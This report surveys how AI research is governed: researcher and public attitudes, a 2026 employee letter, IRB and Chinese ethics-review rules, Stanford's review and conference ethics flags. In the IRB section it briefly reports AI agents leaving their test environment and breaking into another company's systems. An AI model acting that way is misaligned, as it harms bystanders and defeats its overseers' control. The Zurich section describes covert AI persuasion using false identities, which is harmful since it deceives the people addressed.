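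Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations for this. The interviewees may be wrong about their colleagues, who may care more about policy than they admit to one another. Or the interviewees may be right, and the study attracted the few scientists who like to discuss policy. Researchers could find many allies by speaking openly if the first explanation is correct, but few if the second is. The larger surveys cannot show which is correct because they also over-represent people who are willing to answer.

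In these interviews, the people closest to a technology were also often the least interested in governing it, and researchers tended to worry about fields next to their own. A specialist in DNA synthesis, for example, was "amazed" that protein design had no comparable safety norms. Nathan and Hyams connect this with David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it may be too established to change. The scientists who work on a technology early have more influence over it than they realise.

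The interviewees mostly used incentives to explain how their fields behave. Technical work pays best, so people who can solve hard problems choose it over policy. One interviewee described experts leaving Washington for California for the salaries. Incentives could also encourage caution. It would ruin a DNA company if somebody used its product to release a deadly virus, and academics follow research rules partly because they would otherwise lose their funding.

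The interviewees criticised universities less than companies. Nathan and Hyams pressed one senior academic, who also worked on AI in the private sector, on how to make AI development safer at an early stage. He hesitated, then suggested regulating the large technology companies. Few interviewees criticised academic incentives directly, but one who did pointed out that warning the world about a dangerous technology encourages other academics to explore it.

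People are sometimes wrong about why their colleagues act as they do, and explaining that behavior by incentives makes their own field look less blameworthy. But this explanation agrees with the evidence from the drug trials described earlier, and trial records and interviews have quite different weaknesses.

The interviewees mostly took self-regulation by scientists for granted. Some thought only people at the cutting edge could understand the issues well enough, and one biologist complained that his field could not get anyone else to govern it. Hardly anyone, apart from one person who worked for the European Commission, raised the idea that everyone affected by a technology should help govern it.

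### What the public thinks

The public is much less optimistic about AI than experts are. In Pew's surveys, 56% of experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, and 76% of experts but only 24% of the public thought it would benefit them personally. But the two groups largely agreed about regulation. About six in ten adults and a majority of experts were more worried about too little regulation than too much, and 62% of adults were not confident that the government would regulate AI well.

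Americans also think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative panel to rate each field on thirteen items from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for seven of them, with higher scores always more favourable.

| Item | AI science, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
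|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Not cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Taking responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Benefiting people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues say that perceived unintended consequences drive the negative view of AI science. AI scores worst on this item, which also shows the largest gap with climate science. But it does not fully explain the negative view. The largest gap with science in general is in trustworthiness (0.59 points), and the gaps in personal benefit and shared values are at least as large as the gap in unintended consequences (0.52).

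AI scientists score only 0.11 points below scientists in general on cutting corners, and the same on taking responsibility for mistakes. People do not seem to regard AI scientists as much more careless or careerist than other scientists, but they are more doubtful about where the work is leading and whether AI scientists share their values.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) reports that in 2024 only 28% of those asked about AI scientists agreed that they were trustworthy, compared with 55% of those asked about scientists in general. A further 45% neither agreed nor disagreed about AI scientists. Asked whom they trusted to act in their best interest, 12% of people trusted AI scientists a lot or a great deal, compared with 36% for scientists and 5% for business leaders. The lower trust in AI scientists may partly reflect whom people picture, since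 many of the best-known ones run companies.

Opinion did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had used AI by then. It is also not very partisan. In 2025, liberals rated AI science 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, whereas the difference was 0.85 for science in general.

None of this shows that AI scientists deserve less trust than others, because most people have little chance to observe how they work. But public distrust can affect which safeguards are possible. Self-regulation requires people to take researchers' word for something they cannot check, and they are less likely to do that if they distrust the field.

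### The July 2026 letter

The surveys mostly missed employees of frontier developers, but more than a thousand of them have since signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, published on 28 July 2026. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The entries included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three quarters therefore came from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google and Meta employ many times more people. The named signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but also recruiters and sales staff, so not all of them are scientists.

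The statement asks the US government to help build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with an outside body to support it, rather than a pause.

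Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing therefore probably carried little professional risk for most employees of the two companies, though nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names.

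The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. It also reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would rather have companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. A signature therefore shows agreement that the tools should exist, but not on when to use them.

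The decision to address the government has two plausible readings. If the race models are right, a company that slows down alone gives up its position for a limited gain in safety, so a responsible employee would ask for a rule that binds everyone. But the letter requires no sacrifice from its signatories, so it also lets senior executives share a concern about speed while they keep the same pace.

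It may still have been useful. Schulman thought its main value was making people aware that others also see the need to coordinate. If the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed had underestimated their colleagues' concern, a public list of names is a good way to correct that mistake.

### From stated values to conduct

According to Zhang and colleagues, more than 3,000 Google employees signed an earlier petition, in 2018, asking the company to give up Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse images. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people resigned over it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The campaign is an encouraging example, but its demand was easier to meet than a change in the pace of AI development would be, because it was specific and Google could act without anyone else's agreement.

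The resignations can be roughly compared with what researchers say they would do. In the 2019 survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Project Maven did not build such weapons, and most of Google's staff did not work on AI, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, it is much easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to give up a salary, and the survey answer also covers people who would threaten to resign but stay.

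Many researchers' views on training data differ from what AI companies have done. Only a quarter of the researchers in the UCL survey thought that companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among those in industry, 43% said that companies should need explicit permission from the creator. Yet AI companies had already trained their leading models largely on material from the web, mostly without asking its authors. The researchers may still have been sincere, since few of them can decide what data their company uses, and some may have objected internally and lost.

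The same applies to most of the values in these surveys. A researcher can sincerely support more safety work while working at a company that spends little on it. Stated values predict conduct better when the person holding them has the authority to act, so the chief executives and chief scientists who signed the July letter are more important to watch than the other signatories.

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, was on the launch-day list. His resignation is public, but most choices that would test a signatory's sincerity, such as whether to report a worrying test result or argue for delaying a release, happen inside companies and leave little public record. Researchers could ask people about past choices instead of hypothetical ones, but the answers would still depend on memory and on a wish to look good. Committees that review research before it starts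 do leave some record of what a scientist proposed and what the committee made them change.

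## Ethics boards at universities and in Chinese law

US rules require an institutional review board to keep records for at least three years, including research proposals, the minutes of its meetings and its reasons for demanding changes. Federal officials can inspect these records, but the rules give the public no right to see them. Outsiders therefore know the boards mainly through the rules that govern them, a few studies and occasional scandals. The rules grew out of abuses in medical research and do not cover most work on AI.

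### How a project comes before a US board

The main US rules on research with people are called the Common Rule. Before a board considers whether a project is ethical, the institution must decide whether the rule covers it.

The project must count as research. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Some people have argued that gathering data only to train or check an algorithm does not qualify. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, accepts this only for an algorithm that nobody will use on other data. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), it compares any other algorithm to a diagnostic test, which researchers develop on some patients to use on many more.

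The project must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person with whom the researchers interact, whose surroundings they manipulate for the study, or whose identifiable private information they use. Living people wrote much of the text used to train models, but what they posted for anyone to read is generally not private. SACHRP doubts that the line between public and private still makes sense online, where people often have to share information to take part in ordinary life.

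The rule applies only to research that a federal department carries out, pays for or regulates. Many universities choose to apply it to everything their staff do, but a company that trains a model with its own money doesn't have to follow it. The main exception is medicine. According to NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (federal agencies now use this term for AI), researchers who develop AI to detect a disease may need a board's approval even if they use only data stripped of names, because Food and Drug Administration rules don't distinguish between data that identify a patient and data that don't.

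Finally, the project must not be exempt. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) lists eight kinds of exempt research, including many surveys and the reuse of identifiable information that is already public. Research that uses a million public forum posts downloaded with their usernames will therefore usually be exempt.

Few AI projects go through full ethics review. In a 2021 study, only 13.9% of the papers using data from the discussion site Reddit mentioned an IRB or a similar term, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* The other teams may not have broken any rules, because research on public posts seldom needs approval.

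A project that needs approval goes to a board of at least five people, who must include a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the institution. If the risk is no greater than that of everyday life and the type of project is on the government's list, the chair or one experienced member can approve it, but only the full board can reject it. At a full meeting, most of the members must attend and most of those present must vote in favour for a project to be approved. On a five-member board, three people can therefore hold the meeting and two of them can approve the project.

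The board checks that the researchers have kept risks to participants low and that those risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. It also considers how the researchers choose participants, whether they will obtain consent, and how they will protect privacy. It can demand changes, refuse approval or stop a project already under way. University officials can block a project the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has rejected.

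SACHRP expects that the few AI studies that need review would mostly get expedited review, and that boards would very likely waive consent. It concludes that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting the people whose data it uses. Institutions can set stricter rules. Marymount University's policy, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, requires IRB review for any research that uses AI, whether or not it involves people. But the university notes that most of these projects may qualify for exemption, so the policy mainly ensures that someone looks at them.

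### Harm to people outside the study

Even when a board reviews an AI project, it must disregard much of the harm that people worry AI will cause. Under Section 46.111 of the rule, its members are not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh the project's risks.

Elisa Hurley, then head of PRIM&R, a professional body for people who oversee research ethics, illustrates the consequences in *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022). Hospitals and insurers in the US used an algorithm to predict which patients would benefit from more intensive care. Its designers used past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to healthcare, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A board reviewing a study to build such an algorithm would look at the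 patients whose records the researchers used and find little risk to them, because the harm falls on other patients after the study is over.

Without the clause, a board could block a study of policing or welfare because its members feared what politicians would do with the results. Board members have no special skill in predicting how politicians will use research, and some would be tempted to reject studies whose conclusions they disliked. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* acknowledges that worries about boards overreaching are legitimate.

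But the rule is lopsided, because boards may count the value of new knowledge to society in a project's favour while ignoring the damage that knowledge could do. SACHRP points out that AI research benefits from this, since its most important harms affect groups instead of individual participants. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* also argues that the clause restricts boards unnecessarily.

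The clause excludes only the effects of applying research findings. Research can also harm bystanders while it is under way, and SACHRP recommends that boards try to reduce this risk even when those people are not legally research subjects. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, causes this kind of harm. The clause would not stop a board from asking about this danger, but in practice boards would review few such tests.

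### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

One well-known AI experiment clearly involved people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The members did not know they were arguing with AI. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, and the replies tailored to the reader had a success rate of 18%, The Decoder reports.

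404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that in some comments the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, somebody who worked with trauma patients, or a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement. A separate AI read people's posting histories to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In its instructions, the researchers falsely told it that these people had given informed consent and that it therefore did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

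An ethics committee had seen the plan in 2024. Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling participants, and their undisclosed AI accounts broke the forum's rules. The forum's moderators, whose post is in the AI Incident Database, said the researchers also changed the design without going back to the committee.

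The committee could not stop them because its advice was not binding. Swiss law requires formal approval for research on diseases and the human body, but not for a social experiment of this kind.

The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university declined to block publication because it thought this would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators then told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university told 404 Media that it would investigate, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before the studies began.

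The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of studying AI persuasion justified it. They had a point, since people who know they are arguing with an AI may respond differently, and someone with worse motives could run the same accounts without telling anyone. But the moderators noted that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks.

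There is little reason to doubt that the researchers meant well. They judged their own project important enough to override the people they had asked for advice, which they could not have done if the decision had been binding. Under the Common Rule, the study would have needed a board's approval, since research that deceives people is exempt only if they agree in advance to be misled. A US board might still have waived consent if it considered the risk minimal and the study impracticable without a waiver. But if it had made compliance with the forum's rules a condition of approval, the researchers would have had to comply.

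A company with no federal funding could have run the same experiment without asking any board. In 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for a week to study whether emotions spread online. The resulting paper was published in 2014, and two of its authors had worked on it at Cornell University. Cornell's board decided it had no authority over the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

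### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University set up a separate review in 2020 for the harms that IRBs leave out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe it in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Applicants to a participating grant programme write a statement about the harm their project could do to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explain how they will reduce the risk. The programme judges scientific merit as usual. For the proposals it wants to fund, a panel of faculty members from several disciplines reads the statement, points out risks the researchers missed and asks for stronger precautions where needed. The researchers cannot receive the money until they complete this process.

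In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, involving too few of the people affected, dual use, and unrepresentative data. It asked 16 teams to respond to its comments, according to The Stanford Daily.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the review. All of them were willing to submit future projects to it, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their research. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The Stanford Daily reports that the figure was 67% among teams that had to respond to comments.

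Busy researchers were willing to go through an extra review again, which is encouraging. But they were reporting on themselves to colleagues who helped run a process their grants had depended on, and the people who evaluated the review had also created it. The evaluation had no comparison group of teams without a review, so it is unclear how many would have changed their designs anyway. It also could not show whether the changes prevented any harm, which would take years to emerge and might be impossible to trace to one grant.

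Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. The average was roughly $420,000 per proposal, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Bias was an issue in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use the algorithm to find and develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, so they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The panel then began to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is good evidence that a review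 can improve a project when the researchers want help.

There is less evidence on what happens when they do not. If the panel thinks the risks outweigh the benefits even after precautions, it tells the funder, but Stanford HAI describes no project that lost its money this way. Researchers who can find another source of funding do not have to take part. Stanford HAI therefore wants the National Science Foundation, a major US government funder, to ask applicants about possible harm to society as well as benefits. The European Union has already tied ethics review to funding on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to the EU's research programme first completed a checklist on the ethical issues in their own work, and programme staff or outside experts then checked every proposal in line for funding.

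### China's rules for universities and companies

China's rules apply to private companies and don't depend on who funds the research. Its 2023 ethics review measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that could threaten health, the environment or public order. On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures for AI, which took effect immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation.

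Article 2 applies the new measures to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Under Article 9, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee and give it the staff, money and space to work independently. Article 10 requires the committee to include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It also keeps the 2023 membership rules, which require at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation.

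Under Articles 11 and 12, an organisation without a suitable committee can send its projects to an outside service centre. The project leader has to describe the algorithm, the data sources, the tests and the expected users. The application must also include an emergency plan and an assessment of the risks of the technology's expected uses, a requirement that is nearly the opposite of the US clause on long-range effects.

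At least five members with different kinds of expertise must attend a full meeting (Article 14). Article 15 lists what they should examine:

- whether the work has social value and its benefits justify its risks;
- whether the data and design are fair;
- whether the system is robust and users can control it;
- whether the developers disclose its purpose, workings and risks;
- whether they keep records that allow others to trace decisions;
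- whether they protect privacy.

The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, ask for changes or reject it, though it can extend the deadline for complex cases (Article 16). Applicants have three working days to appeal the decision. If the appeal has sufficient grounds, the committee must decide again within seven working days. After approval, the committee generally has to review the project at least every 12 months and can suspend or end it if the risks change (Article 17).

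Articles 19 and 20 allow a simpler review by two or more members when the risks are no higher than those of daily life, similar to expedited review in the US. Article 27 generally limits review to 72 hours in public emergencies.

Stricter rules apply to three kinds of work on an official list: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health. After the committee approves such a project, experts organised by the authorities have another 30 days to check the committee's opinion (Articles 22 and 23). The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' view, and must generally review the project at least every six months (Articles 24 and 25).

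Article 26 makes an exception for some AI services that Chinese law already requires to register with the authorities or get their approval. If ethical compliance is part of that process, the expert check may be unnecessary. Many public chatbots have to register, so the exception could cover some of the best-known systems on the list.

### Company committees and political control

The company appoints and pays the committee that reviews its work, so a member who delays an important product risks annoying an employer. The project leader also writes the risk assessment that the review depends on. US boards have a similar weakness, since universities appoint them and want research grants. But university board members are less likely to lose money when a project stops, and a company under competitive pressure has more reason to choose agreeable members. The expert check helps only with the projects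 on the list.

The government's idea of harm is also a problem. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which covers an earlier draft, describes the committees' task as confirming that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The final version lists systems that can influence public opinion among those that need extra scrutiny. This could protect people from covert persuasion like the Zurich team's, but it could equally prevent researchers from building tools that help citizens criticise officials, and the measures don't distinguish between the two. A broad duty to consider harm to society gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as harm, which is the worry behind the narrower US rule.

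It is also too early to know whether the measures work. They are only six months old, and although organisations must register listed projects and submit annual reports to the authorities, Article 30 does not require anyone to publish the registrations or reports. Article 32 relies on penalties in other laws, so the measures' effect will depend heavily on how officials apply those penalties. China requires review in some cases where the US does not, but there is not yet good reason to say that this has made AI research safer.

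### One project under three systems

Suppose a team trains a model on published biology papers, then uses written questions to test whether it can help someone produce a dangerous virus. The purpose is good because developers need to know this before they release a model. Since the team recruits no volunteers and grows no microbes, neither a board that reviews research on people nor a biosafety committee would have anything to inspect.

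| | US institutional review board | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | China's 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the project need review? | Usually not, since the text is public and there are no participants | Yes, if a participating programme pays for it | Yes, because of the possible risk to life and health |
| Who reviews it? | Usually nobody | A faculty panel from several disciplines | The organisation's own committee or a service centre |
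| Do reviewers consider misuse of the model? | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the risk assessment |
| When must they decide? | No decision needed | Before the researchers receive the money | Within 30 days, or longer for complex cases |
| Who checks later? | Nobody | The researchers, under the precautions they promised | The committee, generally at least every 12 months |

Now suppose the team recruits 40 students to plan a harmless laboratory task with or without the model, to find out how much it helps real people. At a US university, an IRB would normally review this project. The board would protect the students from a minor risk by checking that they had agreed to take part and that the researchers kept their answers confidential. It would still not weigh the main risk, that somebody could later misuse the model or the published results, because of the clause on long-range effects.

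At Stanford, the panel could ask who would have access to the model, whether the team planned to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how much detail the paper would give. The answers could lead the team to change the design before training began. If the same team worked at a US company with private money, Stanford's panel would not review the project, and in most cases no IRB would either.

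In China, a company team would face the same review as a university team. But a model that answers questions about viruses does not clearly fit any of the three categories on the list. If it were also a general chatbot, the authorities might decide that it could influence public opinion and require an expert check. A narrow biology model might get only the committee's review, although it could be more dangerous. The ministries can revise the list, and adding dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities would fix this gap.

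### Whether boards would agree

A wider duty to review AI research would help more if boards judged similar projects in similar ways. There is little direct evidence on how consistently they judge AI projects, but medical researchers sometimes have to submit the same study to many boards, so disagreements are easy to see. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 on a study that only observed care at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months getting approval.

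Local conditions can justify some of these differences, but it is hard to see how they could justify all of them. Boards also disagree about basic terms such as "minimal risk". In a survey published in 2004, Seema Shah and colleagues asked 188 board chairs to rate the risk of common procedures for children. Most (81%) rated a single blood draw as minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over it and 27% more than a minor increase. These procedures have long safety records. A committee deciding whether an AI experiment is riskier than daily life has much less evidence, and in both the US and China its decision can determine whether the experiment gets a full review.

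For *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, Morton (2021) observed eight meetings at which research ethics committees discussed 17 applications. She describes their reasoning as adjusting general principles and judgements about the particular case until the two fit together. If this is right, sensible committees could start from the same principles and still reach different conclusions. She did not measure how often this happens.

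Since 2020, US institutions that collaborate on a federally supported study have generally had to rely on a single ethics board. This saves a great deal of time and prevents contradictory decisions. But it also hides disagreement, because nobody learns what the other boards would have decided. Even if several boards agreed, that wouldn't show they were right, since they could all overlook the same danger.

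Boards' effect on safety is even harder to measure than their consistency, partly because when a board stops or improves a study, there is no record of the harm the study would have done. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of US boards and found plenty of evidence that the boards' procedures and decisions vary, but important questions about whether the boards work remained unanswered. Researchers can more easily follow papers that receive ethics flags at AI conferences, because many of the papers and some of the reviews are public.

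## Ethics review at AI conferences: what happened to flagged papers

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Three of the most important are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). At all three, reviewers can attach an ethics flag to a paper, even if no IRB had to approve the research. Acceptance matters a great deal for academic careers, so authors have good reason to take reviewers seriously. But reviewers see a paper only after its authors have done most of the research.

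### Who can flag a paper and who can reject it

Authors who submit to NeurIPS fill in a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and possible harm to society. Reviewers can flag a paper for serious concerns in any of eight areas, including privacy, security, discrimination and research on people. NeurIPS (2026) sends flagged papers to ethics reviewers, whose comments go to the authors and the ordinary reviewers. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says that such rejections are rare and that it has invited the affected authors to revise and resubmit.

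ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications. Reviewers can flag a paper much as they do at NeurIPS, though suspected plagiarism or fraud goes straight to the program chairs. Authors need not deal comprehensively with risks from unforeseeable or speculative uses of a general-purpose method. This exemption is reasonable for a small improvement to an algorithm, but it could also apply to a method that makes AI models more capable at everything, including dangerous tasks.

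ICLR described its procedure in detail in 2023. Five program chairs sorted 190 flagged papers, handled some themselves and passed others to an ethics committee, which examined at least 20 closely. Five papers were accepted on the condition that their authors satisfy the committee before publication. The chairs gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so ethics experts may never have looked at some of the lower-scoring papers.

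### From impact statements to ethics review

In 2020, NeurIPS piloted ethics review and began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. It replaced the statement with the checklist in 2021.

Several teams studied the statements. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors differed in how specific they were about possible harms and how certain they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from all the 2020 papers, concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. David Liu and colleagues read 231 statements from 2021 and found that authors also disagreed about who was responsible for preventing harm. These studies covered only what authors wrote, so they could not show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research.

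NeurIPS expanded ethics review in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions to the main track. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made specific changes, and the authors revised all eight enough to be published. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the changes in time.

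Bengio and colleagues wanted the reviews to educate authors, not police them. The ethics reviewers often asked authors only to discuss the problem in the paper. Sometimes they asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could use the data. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews.

By 2023, the number of flagged papers had risen to 502, but the share had fallen from 4.4% to 3.8% in a year. NeurIPS (2023) took the falling share, along with other trends, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Another possible reason for the fall is that reviewers in the main track now had to name a specific area of concern. In 2022, 80 of the 362 flagged papers in that track had no area marked, and some of those reviewers might not have flagged a paper if they had been required to name one.

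### How often reviewers agree

In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent sets of reviewers. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were probably responding to something real. But the second set didn't flag 20 of the 23 papers the first set did, so an author who ignores an ethics flag and submits the paper elsewhere has a good chance of not being flagged again.

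The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both ethics reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of papers with two ethics reviews, and only one found an issue in another 26%.

Some flags were mistakes. Reviewers at NeurIPS flagged papers because they disliked how the authors had presented their results. NeurIPS (2022) confirmed ethical issues in only 31 of 81 flagged papers in its track for datasets and benchmarks. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) report in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that reviewers at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology, commonly gave no reason for a flag or flagged a paper for lacking an optional ethics section.

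Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the 2021 review, the NeurIPS chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance, papers on generating faces or voices, and papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons.

### What authors changed after rejection

ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) uses ICLR's records to examine what authors do once the reviewers who objected no longer have power over the paper.

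The dataset contains 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the papers, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR received several times as many submissions by the end of the period as at the start, which explains much of the increase.

The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or authors had withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of coauthors before submitting it again, so the team searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for likely matches. They read the 601 best matches and kept 446. For each one, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

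| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access to data or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

In total, authors changed the method or procedure in 76 papers (17%). Some obtained consent, went to an IRB or removed information that identified people. Others added safety tests or changed who could get the data.

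Nishi and colleagues attribute the low figure to reviewers losing their leverage after a rejection. Authors have an incentive to promise improvements while reviewers can still raise their scores. Once the paper is rejected, the promise no longer gains them anything, and the reviewers at the next conference may not notice the problem. The team read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions during review that were missing from the later version.

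In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did. Authors who received such reviews would sensibly spend their time on the technical complaints, since those were probably why the paper was rejected.

The team invited 25 authors to an interview and three accepted. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another had mostly added tables and metrics, and complained that reviewers kept objecting to text that was no longer there. The third thought several of the concerns were fair and recruited 5,000 people to relabel the data, but saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. In the published quotations, none of the three describes a broken promise. The evidence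 for that part of the explanation comes from the review histories, and the team doesn't report how many of them contained a broken promise.

Some cases may have a more innocent explanation in the conference calendar. ICLR scheduled its 2026 decisions for 22 January, and full papers were due at ICML on 28 January. Authors had been able to read their reviews since November, but anyone who waited for the decision had six days to prepare the next submission, which is enough time to rewrite an introduction but rarely enough to collect new data.

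### Is 17% low?

Nishi and colleagues correctly count a change in wording as a failure to change the research, but an ethics reviewer would often have asked for nothing more. Many of the 153 papers with new wording would have passed under the more lenient standard that NeurIPS applied in 2021. Just over half of the author teams made some visible response, counting both those 153 papers and the 76 that changed their methods or procedures.

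Some flags may have been mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, 35% of flags were judged groundless by both ethics reviewers. At that rate, about 158 of the 446 flagged ICLR papers needed no change, which could account for most of the 217 that showed none. Even if all 76 papers that changed in method or procedure had a real problem, they would make up only 26% of the papers that did, up from 17% of all flagged papers. This correction is rough, because the rate of mistaken flags at ICLR may be quite different.

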